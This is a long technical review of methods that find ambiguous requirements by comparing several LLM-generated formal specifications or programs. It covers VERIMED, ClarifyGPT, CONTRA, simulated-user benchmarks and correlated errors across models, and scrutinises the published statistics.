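Suppose a requirement has two readings and the model writes the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. In N separate calls, the chance that every sample shows the first reading is p^N, and the chance that every sample shows the second is (1 − p)^N. The check finds the ambiguity in all other cases, so its chance of success is

`1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N`

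The table gives this chance in per cent for several values of N, depending on how often the model writes the rarer reading:

| Samples | Rarer reading 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 48 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 94 | 67 | 41 | 23 |
| 10 | over 99 | 89 | 65 | 40 |
| 29 | over 99 | over 99 | 95 | 77 |

VERIMED uses five samples, which is nearly always enough to detect an even split between two readings. But five samples will more often than not miss a reading that has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample. A 95% chance of finding that reading takes 29 samples, and if the reading has only a 5% chance of appearing, it takes 59. In general, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the probability of the rarer reading.

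Li, Wu and colleagues settled on ten samples because more samples barely raised the chance that at least one was correct. That reasoning doesn't apply to ambiguity detection, because a disagreement check needs at least one translation of each reading, including readings the model seldom produces.

More samples also produce more false alarms. If a requirement is clear but the model mistranslates it 2% of the time, five samples will produce a disagreement about 10% of the time, and 29 samples about 44% of the time. One remedy is to flag a requirement only when a second group has at least two members. With 29 samples, this would still detect a reading that appears in 10% of translations 80% of the time. The 2% error rate would trigger a flag at most 11% of the time, and less often if the errors differ from one another.

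All of this depends on *p*, the probability that the model writes a given reading, which can differ from the share of people who would understand the sentence that way. Engineers might be evenly split over whether "within 33 to 40" includes the endpoints. But if the model includes them 99% of the time, five samples will contain both readings in only about one case in twenty. The remaining choices (sampling temperature, models and prompt) are mostly meant to make the rarer reading appear more often.

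### Temperature, models and prompts

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word or symbol. At zero, the model almost always picks the most likely one, so repeated translations are nearly the same and a disagreement check has few differences to detect. Hall and Eiers used a temperature of 1.0 to find ambiguities, and Li, Wu and colleagues used 0.7.

The effect is larger than these numbers indicate. At temperature T, a model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two readings differ in a single symbol, `<` or `≤`, and the model gives the rarer one a probability of 10% at temperature 1.0. At 0.7 this falls to about 4%, and at 0.5 to about 1%. The chance that five samples include both readings falls from 41% to 19% and then to 6%. A high temperature is therefore the natural choice for detecting ambiguity,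 though it also makes mistakes more likely.

Using several models also adds variety, since a reading that is rare for one may be common for another. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a commercial Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Three models translate the same question and answer into logic, and by default the service gives a verdict only if all three translations support the same claim. Otherwise, it shows the user two of the translations and a situation in which they differ.

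In a test with 1,689 decisions, requiring three translations to agree instead of using one cut the service's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut its correct approvals from 317 to 169. This drop in correct approvals suggests that three models often disagree about text that one of them has translated well enough, although the test measured approvals of answers rather than flags on requirements. The checks take 5 to 15 seconds on average, which may be slow for a chatbot but hardly matters for a requirement that engineers will use for years.

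Saha and colleagues combined both methods, running Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. The four translations were equivalent for 86.7% of 98 instructions for robots, which average 9 words, but for only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. A check that flags three quarters of its input doesn't help anyone decide what to read first, so it makes sense to split long passages into single rules before translating them.

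In this experiment, formulas that differed in form usually differed in meaning too. The published percentages imply that comparing them by meaning instead of by form turned an apparent disagreement into an agreement for only two of the instructions and two of the law sections. The automata were still needed to establish this and to provide the witnesses.

Saha and colleagues also examined the robot instructions by hand, and their counts can be used to estimate how many ambiguous instructions the comparison missed. Some instructions tell a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there, without making clear whether it may pass through the second place before it reaches the first. The counts imply that 14 of the 98 instructions have this ambiguity and that 7 more contain a word such as "there" that could refer to either of two places. The translations disagreed on only 13 of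 the 98 instructions, so at least 8 of these 21 ambiguous instructions produced four equivalent formulas.

The prompts may partly explain this. Each one contained five worked examples taken from earlier benchmark data, and the reference formulas for these robot instructions consistently allow the robot to visit the second place early. Examples like these show the model which reading to choose. They probably improve its benchmark score, but they also push *p* towards 1, which makes a disagreement check less effective.

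Examples in the prompt can also help a model produce both readings of an ambiguous sentence. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested models on five kinds of ambiguity, with 200 sentences each. In "The boy saw the man with the telescope", for example, either person may have the telescope. When the prompt explained how to translate the parts of a sentence but showed no ambiguous example, a model's five most probable translations hardly ever included both readings and tended to be variations on one. When the prompt contained examples of both readings, some models produced them in roughly the same proportions as the prompt did. The models were GPT-3.5 and small open ones, all long outdated, so the exact scores matter less now than the effect of the examples.

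Instead of making N separate calls, a program could tell the model to list every reasonable reading of the requirement and write a formula for each. Such a list may well include a reading that the model would choose in only 1% of separate samples. But a model told to find several readings may invent extra ones when the sentence has only one, much as models told to look for ambiguity flagged most clear descriptions. The solver removes some of these extra readings by grouping those with equivalent formulas, even if they are worded differently. It can't remove a far-fetched reading whose formula differs from the others. A list also doesn't show how likely each reading is, whereas separate samples at least show how often the model chooses it.

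*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the admissible readings of a sentence by linguistic analysis instead of sampling, then tests whether a model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If so, it certifies the formula. If an exhaustive search finds no match, it reports that the formula is not derivable, and if the search is inconclusive, it abstains. It can find a rare reading as easily as a common one, provided that the grammar covers it. The guarantee holds only if the analysis never derives a reading that the sentence doesn't have. A certificate also shows only that the formula matches *some* admissible reading, so the author of an ambiguous requirement still has to choose. Grammar is unlikely to help with the dialysate range, where the sentence structure is clear and only the convention about endpoints is unclear.

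### VERIMED on 64 hemodialysis requirements

In May 2026, Hall and Eiers reported the most direct test of the method on requirements. They took 64 safety requirements from a published case study of a hemodialysis machine, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each one five times at temperature 1.0, and compared the results in both directions. The procedure flagged 12 requirements (18.8%).

The clearest finding concerns a sensor that detects air in the blood line. One requirement sets the limit at 0.2 mL of air when the flow is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets it at 0.3 mL for a flow of 200 to 400. The ranges share an endpoint at 200 mL/min, which some formulas included and others didn't, and the solver returned that value as the witness. If both ranges include it, the requirements contradict each other by setting two different limits at that flow. If neither does, the machine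 has no limit there. Each requirement produced four distinct formulas, as expected when each of two endpoints can be included or excluded.

Another flagged requirement forbids starting the blood pump once the machine has confirmed that its filter, the dialyzer, is empty. The wording doesn't make clear whether a pump that is already running may continue. An engineer would probably want to know about both problems.

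Other flags are harder to justify. Under one requirement, the software must put the machine in bypass and sound an alarm if the machine removes more than 200 mL of fluid beyond the set volume. Formalizing this requirement produced two distinct formulas, but VERIMED's loop for rewriting flagged requirements changed little except "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode". Few readers would have seen two meanings in the original, and the formulas may have differed because of the choice of variables.

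Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Hall and Eiers report that 44% of all pairs of formulas agreed. But five samples make 10 pairs per requirement, or 640 in total, and the 52 requirements whose samples all agreed would account for 520 of them, or 81%. The paper also lists 14 distinct formulas for one requirement and 6 for each of two others, which is impossible with five samples.

A likely explanation is that the 12 flagged requirements had 15 samples each. This would give 105 pairs each and 1,780 overall, which matches the width of the confidence interval printed beside the 44%. About a fifth of the pairs within the flagged requirements would then have agreed. But the paper doesn't mention extra samples, so the number of formulas per requirement is not a reliable measure of its ambiguity. The count of 12 flagged requirements may well be right, but it's unclear whether five samples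 were enough to find them all.

More importantly, the experiment has no independent human labels showing which of the 64 requirements competent readers would interpret in different ways. The precision of the 12 flags and the recall (the share of truly ambiguous requirements that the check found) are therefore unknown. A few dialysis engineers could provide both figures with modest effort by labeling all 64 requirements without seeing the formulas.

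Until someone does that, readers should have some caution about assuming the 52 unflagged requirements are unambiguous. If the model would write a second reading of one of them 30% of the time, all five samples would still agree about one time in six.

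## Comparing programs by running them when there is no formula to compare

Most software never gets a formal specification. When a developer describes a function in a sentence or two and a model writes the program directly, a solver has no formulas to compare. Researchers in code generation instead ask the model for several programs from one description, run them on the same inputs, and treat different outputs as a sign that the wording is unclear.

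In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang and colleagues describe a function that must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers and keep the remaining elements in order. One program keeps the first copy of each number, while another drops every number that occurs more than once.

| Input | Keeps the first copy | Drops repeated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | [ ] | [ ] |
| [3, 1, 2] | [3, 1, 2] | [3, 1, 2] |
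| [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 3, 5] |

The programs return the same results on the first two inputs, as they would on any other list without a repeated number. The third input shows that the programs differ, as a solver's witness would. It also makes a simple question for the user, who only has to pick one of the two results.

### Agreement on the tested inputs is not equivalence

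Richter and Papadakis call two programs P and P′ indistinguishable on a set of test inputs T if P(x) = P′(x) for every x in T. Equivalent programs must agree on every possible input. A single differing output therefore proves that two programs are not equivalent, but programs that are indistinguishable on T may still differ on an input outside it.

For the dialysate formulas, a solver immediately finds that including or excluding the endpoints makes a difference at exactly 33 and 40 °C. A program that instead tried 1,000 random temperatures between 0 and 100 °C, each with two decimals, would have only an 18% chance of testing at least one endpoint.

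Test generators therefore target boundary values and unusual cases, but a model that writes the inputs may miss the same case as the model that wrote the programs. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) presents 40 small tasks that each leave one decision open, with two reference programs that implement different choices. For example, a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius could reject a radius of −2 or return −33.51. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of them contained no test that distinguished the two programs.

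Large numbers of generated inputs work better. Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' own test inputs with 1,000 generated ones and counted the tasks on which all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs behaved the same way and were wrong. The count rose by only 3% to 14% on most benchmarks and fell by about half on one.

Programs can also agree on an input by accident. For the description "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", Yang and colleagues pair a program that returns the distinct elements in sorted order with one that returns them in no particular order. They give [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1] as an input on which the two differ, but both programs output [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], because the second puts the numbers in a Python set and the standard interpreter happens to return these five in increasing order. The outputs differ on [1, 8], where the second program returns 8 first.

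Programs sometimes differ in their internal state even when their immediate outputs match. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) tested two independently built implementations of the same communication protocols and found 60 cases where unclear text had led to different behaviour. In 32 of them, the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In another 16, only their internal states differed, and comparing immediate replies would have missed the difference because it appeared only in a later operation.

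### ClarifyGPT

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) introduced this check for unclear requirements. Its models are long outdated, but later systems still use the design or are compared with it.

ClarifyGPT first has a model write some difficult test inputs. A simple program then makes many more by changing them according to their type. For example, it adds 1 to a number, subtracts 1 from it, or repeats an item in a list. Repeating an item exposes the two readings of "remove duplicate occurrences". Next, the model writes 25 programs at a temperature of 0.8. If they all give the same outputs for these inputs, ClarifyGPT treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.

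If the outputs differ, ClarifyGPT groups the programs by their outputs and takes one at random from each group. The question prompt contains three worked examples, the description, the selected programs and an instruction to work out why the programs differ before writing questions about the cause. ClarifyGPT appends the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

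For the user study, Mu and colleagues ran ClarifyGPT on 427 short Python tasks from a hand-checked part of MBPP. It flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, with three people per task. GPT-4's pass rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, and from 51.52% to 60.19% under a stricter set of tests.

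The baseline of 70.96% makes ClarifyGPT's gain look a little larger than it should, because it comes from GPT-4 given only the description. GPT-4 reached 72.68% with three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but no questions. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every task, reached 73.77%. ClarifyGPT's gain over these two baselines is 7 to 8 points rather than 10.

The same ten people labelled 141 of the 427 tasks as ambiguous. Measured against their labels, ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 had a precision of 88.6% and a recall of 87.9%, far better than models achieve when asked directly whether a description is ambiguous. However, the labellers had also answered ClarifyGPT's questions, so they may have remembered which tasks it had flagged.

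Sampling 25 programs made ClarifyGPT about 25 times as expensive as writing one. At the cheaper model's 2023 prices, it still cost only 42 cents per 100 tasks.

### How far programs diverge

ClarifyGPT relies on the assumption that unclear descriptions make a model's programs diverge and that clear ones don't. Yang and colleagues tested this on Orchid, the 1,304-task benchmark of clear and ambiguous descriptions from their detection experiment. Each model wrote five programs per description, and the researchers counted how many of the ten possible pairs conflicted, meaning that one program passed a test that the other failed.

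The first two columns of figures below give the average percentage of conflicting pairs on the tasks taken from HumanEval. The last column is calculated from the second. If even one of five programs behaves differently from the rest, at least four of the ten pairs conflict. An average conflict rate of 17.5% therefore means at most 44% of the descriptions produced any conflict, so at least 56% produced none.

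| Model | Clear | Ambiguous | Ambiguous descriptions with no conflict (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 22.1 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 29 |
| CodeLlama | 24.0 | 38.6 | 3 |

Ambiguous wording makes programs diverge more. But for three of the five models, nearly half or more of the ambiguous descriptions led to five programs that passed and failed exactly the same tests. Comparing outputs would reveal some additional differences, since two programs can fail the same test in different ways.

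Programs written from clear descriptions also conflict, mostly because some of them contain mistakes. This is clearest with CodeLlama, the weakest model. On the tasks from BigCodeBench, a harder collection, it solved only 6% of the clear versions, and its programs conflicted slightly less often when the description was ambiguous (47.6% of pairs) than when it was clear (50.1%).

Comparing programs from different models finds more conflicts but is not much better at detecting ambiguity. On the HumanEval tasks, 30.6% of these program pairs conflicted when the description was clear and 36.5% when it was ambiguous. Most of the disagreement between models therefore did not come from the ambiguity the researchers added.

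Some of the versions meant to be ambiguous also seem to have only one likely reading. One original task asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and its "vague" version asks for "the product of the digits". Few readers would think of leaving out the even digits. If all five programs multiply every digit, they fail the tests, but their agreement hardly shows that the method missed an ambiguity.

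Asking the models directly whether a description was ambiguous did not make up for this, because they flagged clear descriptions almost as readily as ambiguous ones. Finding the unclear words was even harder for them. When one word had two meanings, GPT-4 identified it in 58% of the HumanEval tasks and 34% of the BigCodeBench tasks. Two conflicting programs at least come with an input that shows what the conflict is about.

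### CONTRA

ClarifyGPT looks for a question only after the programs differ. *CONTRA*, published in October 2026, collects possible questions first, then writes programs to check whether the answers would change anything. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ClarifyCodeBench, designed it to avoid both missed questions and pointless ones.

It has three stages:

1. **Discovery.** A model lists questions about the description, partly with the earlier questions in view and partly from scratch. It merges duplicates and repeats the process until two rounds in a row bring nothing new or it reaches a limit. For each question it then writes two plausible answers that fit the description and differ only on the point in question.
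2. **Qualification.** A question has to pass three checks. It must concern behaviour that the task requires, and the description must not already answer it. To reject a question as answered, the model has to cite the text that rules out one of the two answers. The third check runs programs.
3. **Selection.** The model picks one of the remaining questions, reads the user's reply, and decides whether any of the others still needs asking. In the experiments it could ask at most five.

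For the third check, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It also writes at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. On each input, an answer has a stable output if at least two of its three programs produce the same output. CONTRA keeps the question if, on at least one input, both answers have stable outputs and those outputs differ.

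In the duplicates example, the question would be whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or remove it entirely. Given [1, 2, 2], at least two of the three programs in the first group should return [1, 2], and at least two of the three in the second should return [1]. If one of the six programs has a bug, the other two in its group still form the majority. ClarifyGPT lacks this protection, because one faulty program among its 25 is enough to trigger questions.

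A question that fails the check may still matter. Fang and colleagues note that finding no difference doesn't prove the programs are equivalent, and seven inputs can easily miss a rare case. Requiring inputs to be valid under both answers could also exclude the most informative inputs. For example, if one answer is to reject negative radii, a radius of −2 is arguably invalid under that answer.

The researchers tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench, the set of 419 problems with deleted information, and on 80 complete problems. Precision is the share of a method's questions that match a listed question not yet covered, and recall is the share of listed questions that the method asks. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table gives percentages averaged over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

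| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model free to ask or write code | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Second agent reviews that choice | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with each of the four models. ClarifyGPT did much worse than in its own study. Five of every six questions it asked were not on the annotators' list, which fits the finding that programs often differ for reasons other than the wording of the requirement. The comparison slightly underrates all the methods, because a sensible question counts as unnecessary if the annotators didn't think of it. Even so, CONTRA missed more than 60% of the listed questions, and more than half of the questions it asked weren't on the list.

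Running six programs per question improved F1 less than either checking whether the description already answered the question or the final selection stage. With GPT-5-mini, the full method had an F1 of 35.4. This fell to 32.6 without the program check, to 29.1 without the check for already answered questions, and to 26.7 without the final selection stage. The program check raised precision from 28.0% to 36.2%, but it discarded some good questions, lowering recall from 38.9% to 34.6%.

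The paper reports false alarms only for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. With this model, CONTRA and the coding assistant Claude Code each asked at least one question on 4 of the 80 complete problems, while OpenHands, another coding assistant, did so on 26. CONTRA found 20.7% of the listed questions, compared with 6.3% for Claude Code and 8.4% for OpenHands.

Better questions barely improved the final programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of programs passed the tests after CONTRA's questions, compared with 56.1% when the model was simply allowed to ask questions. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%, and ClarifyGPT reached 64.0%. These percentages fit a test on 328 problems rather than 419. If so, CONTRA's lead over the next best method was four problems with Gemini and two with GPT-5.5, which could be chance. Some of the details ClarifyCodeBench deleted were redundant, so a model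 may not have needed the answer. In other cases, it probably had the answer and still couldn't solve the problem.

Another version runs the checks only on questions that the selection stage has picked. It needed 66% to 96% fewer checks. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the models, but dropped from 50.5 to 35.7 for Gemini.

Fang and colleagues also built a plug-in for Claude Code that reviews the choices after the assistant has written the code. They tried it on 40 changes from six Python projects. Of the 262 choices it listed, 116 came from its own review of the code and were missing from the assistant's account of its work. In a separate demonstration, the assistant was asked to add support for Brotli compression to a web library, and it made the library announce every format that a component could handle, not only Brotli. The plug-in wrote a test that distinguished the two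 behaviours, which the developer could keep once the choice was settled.

### Simulated users who know the answer

People are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have another language model play the user and answer the clarification questions, using some record of what the user wants. In the larger ClarifyGPT experiments, that record was the set of tests later used to grade the program. The ten human participants saw the tests too.

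This can inflate the gains in two ways. First, the tests contain expected outputs, so the simulated user's answer can reveal details unrelated to the unclear wording, such as the exact format of a result, and the final program may pass because of those details. Second, the simulated user always has an answer. If it is asked whether an empty list should give 0 or an error, it can look for a test with an empty list. A real user may never have thought about empty lists and may give a hasty answer, or one they later regret.

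Access to the tests doesn't explain all of ClarifyGPT's advantage, because GPT-Engineer got its answers from the same kind of simulated user. On the 427 MBPP tasks, ClarifyGPT reached 78.7% with simulated answers and GPT-Engineer reached 73.8%, which supports the claim that ClarifyGPT asked better questions. The comparison is weak evidence of how much either tool would help someone who has no tests to consult. Mu and colleagues take the small gap between 78.7% and the 80.8% reached with human answers as evidence that the simulation is realistic, but the human users had access to the tests too.

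A user who knows the intended behaviour can't make up for a method that asks the wrong questions. Richter and Papadakis repeated the ClarifyGPT procedure with GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous MBPP tasks, using a simulated user who had this knowledge. The pass rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. The gain would probably have been smaller with a real user.

Simulated users can also make a method look worse than it is. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a larger model answered the questions without necessarily knowing what the original request was for, and the researchers expected its answers to be poorer than a real user's.

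Newer benchmarks restrict what the simulated user can reveal. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a fixed script. If a rewrite removed the instruction to sort a list in descending order, the simulated user supplies it only when the model asks about order. In *ABISS* (2026), which concerns database queries, several models vote on whether each question is relevant. The simulated user doesn't reward attempts to extract the reference query, and it states no preference when the hidden information doesn't settle the point. Li and colleagues, who built SWE-Clar, test what the model has learned from the client in a separate run from the one in which it writes the software, because the test questions could themselves give away a missing requirement.

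These precautions limit how much the answers reveal, but they don't test whether real users know what they want, understand the questions, or have the patience to answer five of them.

### What carries over to formal specification

CONTRA's sequence of steps should transfer well to formulas. For each possible question about a requirement, a model could write three formulas that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and a solver would then test whether the two groups differ. The solver wouldn't need seven well-chosen inputs, and if it found no witness, the formulas would be equivalent in every situation that the schema and domain constraints allow. The check for questions that the text already answers doesn't use programs, so it could be used unchanged.

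Testing is still useful when a solver can't decide whether two formulas are equivalent. A program can evaluate both formulas on thousands of sample situations or runs, and any difference it finds shows that they aren't equivalent. As when comparing programs, finding no difference doesn't prove equivalence.

However, comparing programs can wrongly flag a requirement as ambiguous when its author deliberately left room for different behaviours. This happens because a program does one thing, whereas a formula can allow several. Suppose an alarm must sound within five seconds. If one program sounds it after one second and another after three, comparing their behaviour would flag the requirement, although both programs satisfy it. Two correct formulas would both allow any delay up to five seconds, so they would be equivalent.

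The rates may not transfer either. Mitsui points out that repeated programs often agree despite unclear wording, whereas VERIMED's repeated formulas disagreed for 12 of 64 medical requirements. Mitsui suggests that some differences may show up in logic but not in code. This is plausible for details such as an endpoint, which a formula must explicitly include or exclude. But the two results come from different models and very different texts, and the 64 requirements have no independent labels. A fair test would have one model write both programs and formulas for the same requirements, with labels from people who had seen neither.

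## Why formalizations disagree, and when their agreement misleads

A witness proves that two formulas differ, but it doesn't show why. The requirement may be ambiguous, the model may have mistranslated a clear sentence, or the schema or domain constraints may be wrong. The requirement's author has something to decide only in the first case, so it makes sense to look for the cause before asking anyone.

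This problem is common in Amazon's service for checking chatbot answers against a written policy, because three models translate the same text. The Amazon Web Services guide *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes several reasons why the translations may differ. The table covers these reasons, along with translation errors and impossible witnesses.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
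|---|---|---|
| Two readings | Each formula fits the wording, and the witness could really happen | Ask the author |
| Translation error | One formula conflicts with the wording | Repair or discard that formula |
| Two variables for one concept | The formulas use different variables for the same phrase | Merge the variables or add a constraint that links them |
| Inconsistent units | The variable is the same, but its values differ by a factor such as 12 or 100 | State the unit in the variable's description |
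| Missing domain knowledge | The witness describes an impossible situation | Add the missing fact to the domain constraints and compare again |

Variables and units are the easiest to check, because an engineer can usually spot these problems by putting the two formulas side by side.

### Faults in the schema and the domain constraints

In one AWS example, the schema for a company's leave policy contains both `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. One translation of "2 years of service" sets `tenureMonths` to 24, and another sets `monthsOfService` to 24. The phrase is clear to readers, but a solver treats the variables as unrelated numbers, so it could return a witness with 24 months of tenure and no months of service. AWS recommends deleting `monthsOfService` and expanding the description of `tenureMonths` to cover seniority, length of service and similar expressions. It also recommends deleting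 variables that no rule uses, since a model may choose one by mistake.

Translations can also disagree about a single variable if its description is too short. "2 years" may become `tenureMonths = 2` in one translation and `tenureMonths = 24` in another, and "5%" may become an interest rate of 5 or 0.05. The remedy is to put the unit and the conversion rule in the variable's description rather than asking the user what "5%" means. This also fixes the problem for every later requirement that uses the variable.

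Duplicate variables may also explain some of the requirements that VERIMED flagged. One of them, as Hall and Eiers print it, requires that "the dialyzer will be bypassed" if the concentration of the dialysate is incorrect. VERIMED's rewritten version requires the machine both to activate bypass mode and to disconnect the dialyzer from the dialysate. The schema therefore seems to have a separate variable for each, and "bypassed" could refer to either. If an engineer confirms that the two always go together, adding a constraint that the variables are equal would end the disagreement without changing the requirement.

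Impossible witnesses are harder to judge because someone has to know what can happen. Suppose a policy says that part-time employees may not take parental leave, and the schema has separate true-or-false variables for part-time and full-time status. Two models write

- `partTime → ¬leave`
- `¬fullTime → ¬leave`

The solver might return an employee on leave who is both part-time and full-time. This is impossible, so the fix is to add the constraint `¬(partTime ∧ fullTime)` and run the comparison again. The next witness might be a person on leave who is neither. Such a person can exist if the company has contractors, in which case the witness exposes a translation error, because the policy mentions only part-time employees.

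Domain constraints, which are used to rule out impossible witnesses, should leave out whatever the design is supposed to ensure. Adding the other requirements to them can hide real disagreements. For example, one hemodialysis requirement is that the machine stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit. Another is that the pressure stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Hall and Eiers found that the alarm can never trigger if the second requirement holds. If that requirement were a domain constraint, any two formulas for the alarm that differed only when the pressure was too low would come out as equivalent, even though the alarm is meant for failures in which the pressure does fall that low.

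### Telling a translation error from a second reading

If the schema is sound and the witness is possible, the next step is to check whether the wording allows both formulas. "Exceeds" rules out `≥`, for example, but "within 33 to 40°C" allows the endpoints to be included or excluded. It helps to require anyone who discards a formula to point to the words it violates, much as CONTRA requires a model to cite the text that answers a question.

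Some cases fall in between. One flagged hemodialysis requirement is that the arterial and venous connectors "are connected to the patient simultaneously". In VERIMED's rewrite, each connector is attached if and only if the other is. A very literal translation would require both to be attached at all times, so the machine could never stand idle between patients. The words permit this, but no engineer would mean it, so it is hardly a plausible reading.

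Counting how often each formula appears is a less reliable way to tell ambiguity from error. Fang and colleagues argue that a real ambiguity produces the same split repeatedly, while an error usually appears in a single candidate. This is often true, but a reading that the model seldom produces will also appear only once, and a model that formalizes some construction incorrectly will repeat the same error.

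Fang and colleagues tested how much translation errors affect ClarifySTL when it compares candidate formulas to write a question about an ambiguity. Two annotators sorted the candidates into reasonable interpretations and errors. When the system used only the reasonable candidates, 95.1% of its questions identified the real problem and 91.8% were easy to understand. With erroneous candidates mixed in, the shares were 94.3% and 91.0%. The system seems to work well despite a few bad formulas, although the paper doesn't report how many were in the mixture. The test covered only cases where there was an ambiguity to ask about, so it doesn't show whether bad formulas make the system question a clear requirement.

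The test with 50 clear requirements, on which GPT-4o asked no needless questions, addressed false alarms directly. Fang and colleagues ran it with four other models as well:

| Model | No question | Needless question | Uncertain or invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 2 | 6 |

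These results are good, but the test was small. A model that asked no questions about the 50 requirements could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, because a model with that rate would ask no needless questions in about one such test in twenty. The test also covers only the stage that writes questions about ambiguity. In normal use, this stage receives only requirements that the trained detector has flagged, so the figures don't measure the whole system's false-alarm rate.

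Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method sometimes treats errors in the candidate formulas as ambiguities. They take the fact that these errors disappear once the user supplies more information as a sign that the method works. That may well be so, but the user has then had to answer a question about a clear sentence to correct the model's mistake.

### Samples from one model share its habits

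Agreement can also have more than one cause. The wording may be clear, or the model may interpret ambiguous wording the same way every time.

Separate calls to a model do not influence each other, but the same training shapes all of their answers. Suppose a model always takes the brake requirement to mean that the autopilot must be off at the moment the pilot engages the brake. Many engineers might think the autopilot must stay off for as long as the brake is on, but taking more samples from the model will not produce that reading.

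A higher temperature may not solve the problem either, because a reading to which the model gives almost no probability is still unlikely to be sampled. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that code written by one model varied less than the model's training code, and that changing the temperature or the prompt didn't fix this.

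Agreement among samples is therefore evidence about how one model interprets a sentence. Learning how engineers interpret it requires asking them, or at least using translators that don't all have the same habits of interpretation.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions seldom fail on the same input. Some advocates also proposed that testers could accept an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, which is much like accepting a requirement as clear because several formulas agree.

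*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed.

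*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among the reasons for this result. However, Knight and Leveson had tried to remove ambiguities. They rewrote the specification after an earlier trial exposed problems, and if a student's question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest, so difficulty probably caused much of the overlap, rather than the wording. The experiment is still relevant because requirements that haven't been clarified this way give separate translators one more reason to go wrong in the same places.

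*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write whole programs. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Of the million inputs, 429 caused at least two of these programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

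Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Of the groups, 11,844 never failed.

These totals would match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed together on 419 inputs and two others failed together on the remaining 10. In that case, the shared fault would make the majority vote wrong on all 419 inputs in any group with at least two of the 18, while nearly every other group would never be wrong.

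A disagreement check needs less than a vote does, because one program from the 18 and one from the other 30 are enough. If the two sets represented two readings of an unclear sentence, comparing three randomly chosen programs would reveal the ambiguity 72% of the time. The comparison would show no disagreement when all three programs came from the 18 (5% of groups) or all three came from the 30 (23%). It would never reveal the ambiguity if the three samples came from one model that always chose the same reading.

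### What different models add

Models from different companies often learn from similar text, so they may make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

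The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some wrong options are probably tempting to anyone, so the overlap need not come from similar training. The cause makes little difference for detecting ambiguity, because if one reading of a sentence is so natural that every good model chooses it, adding another won't reveal the alternative.

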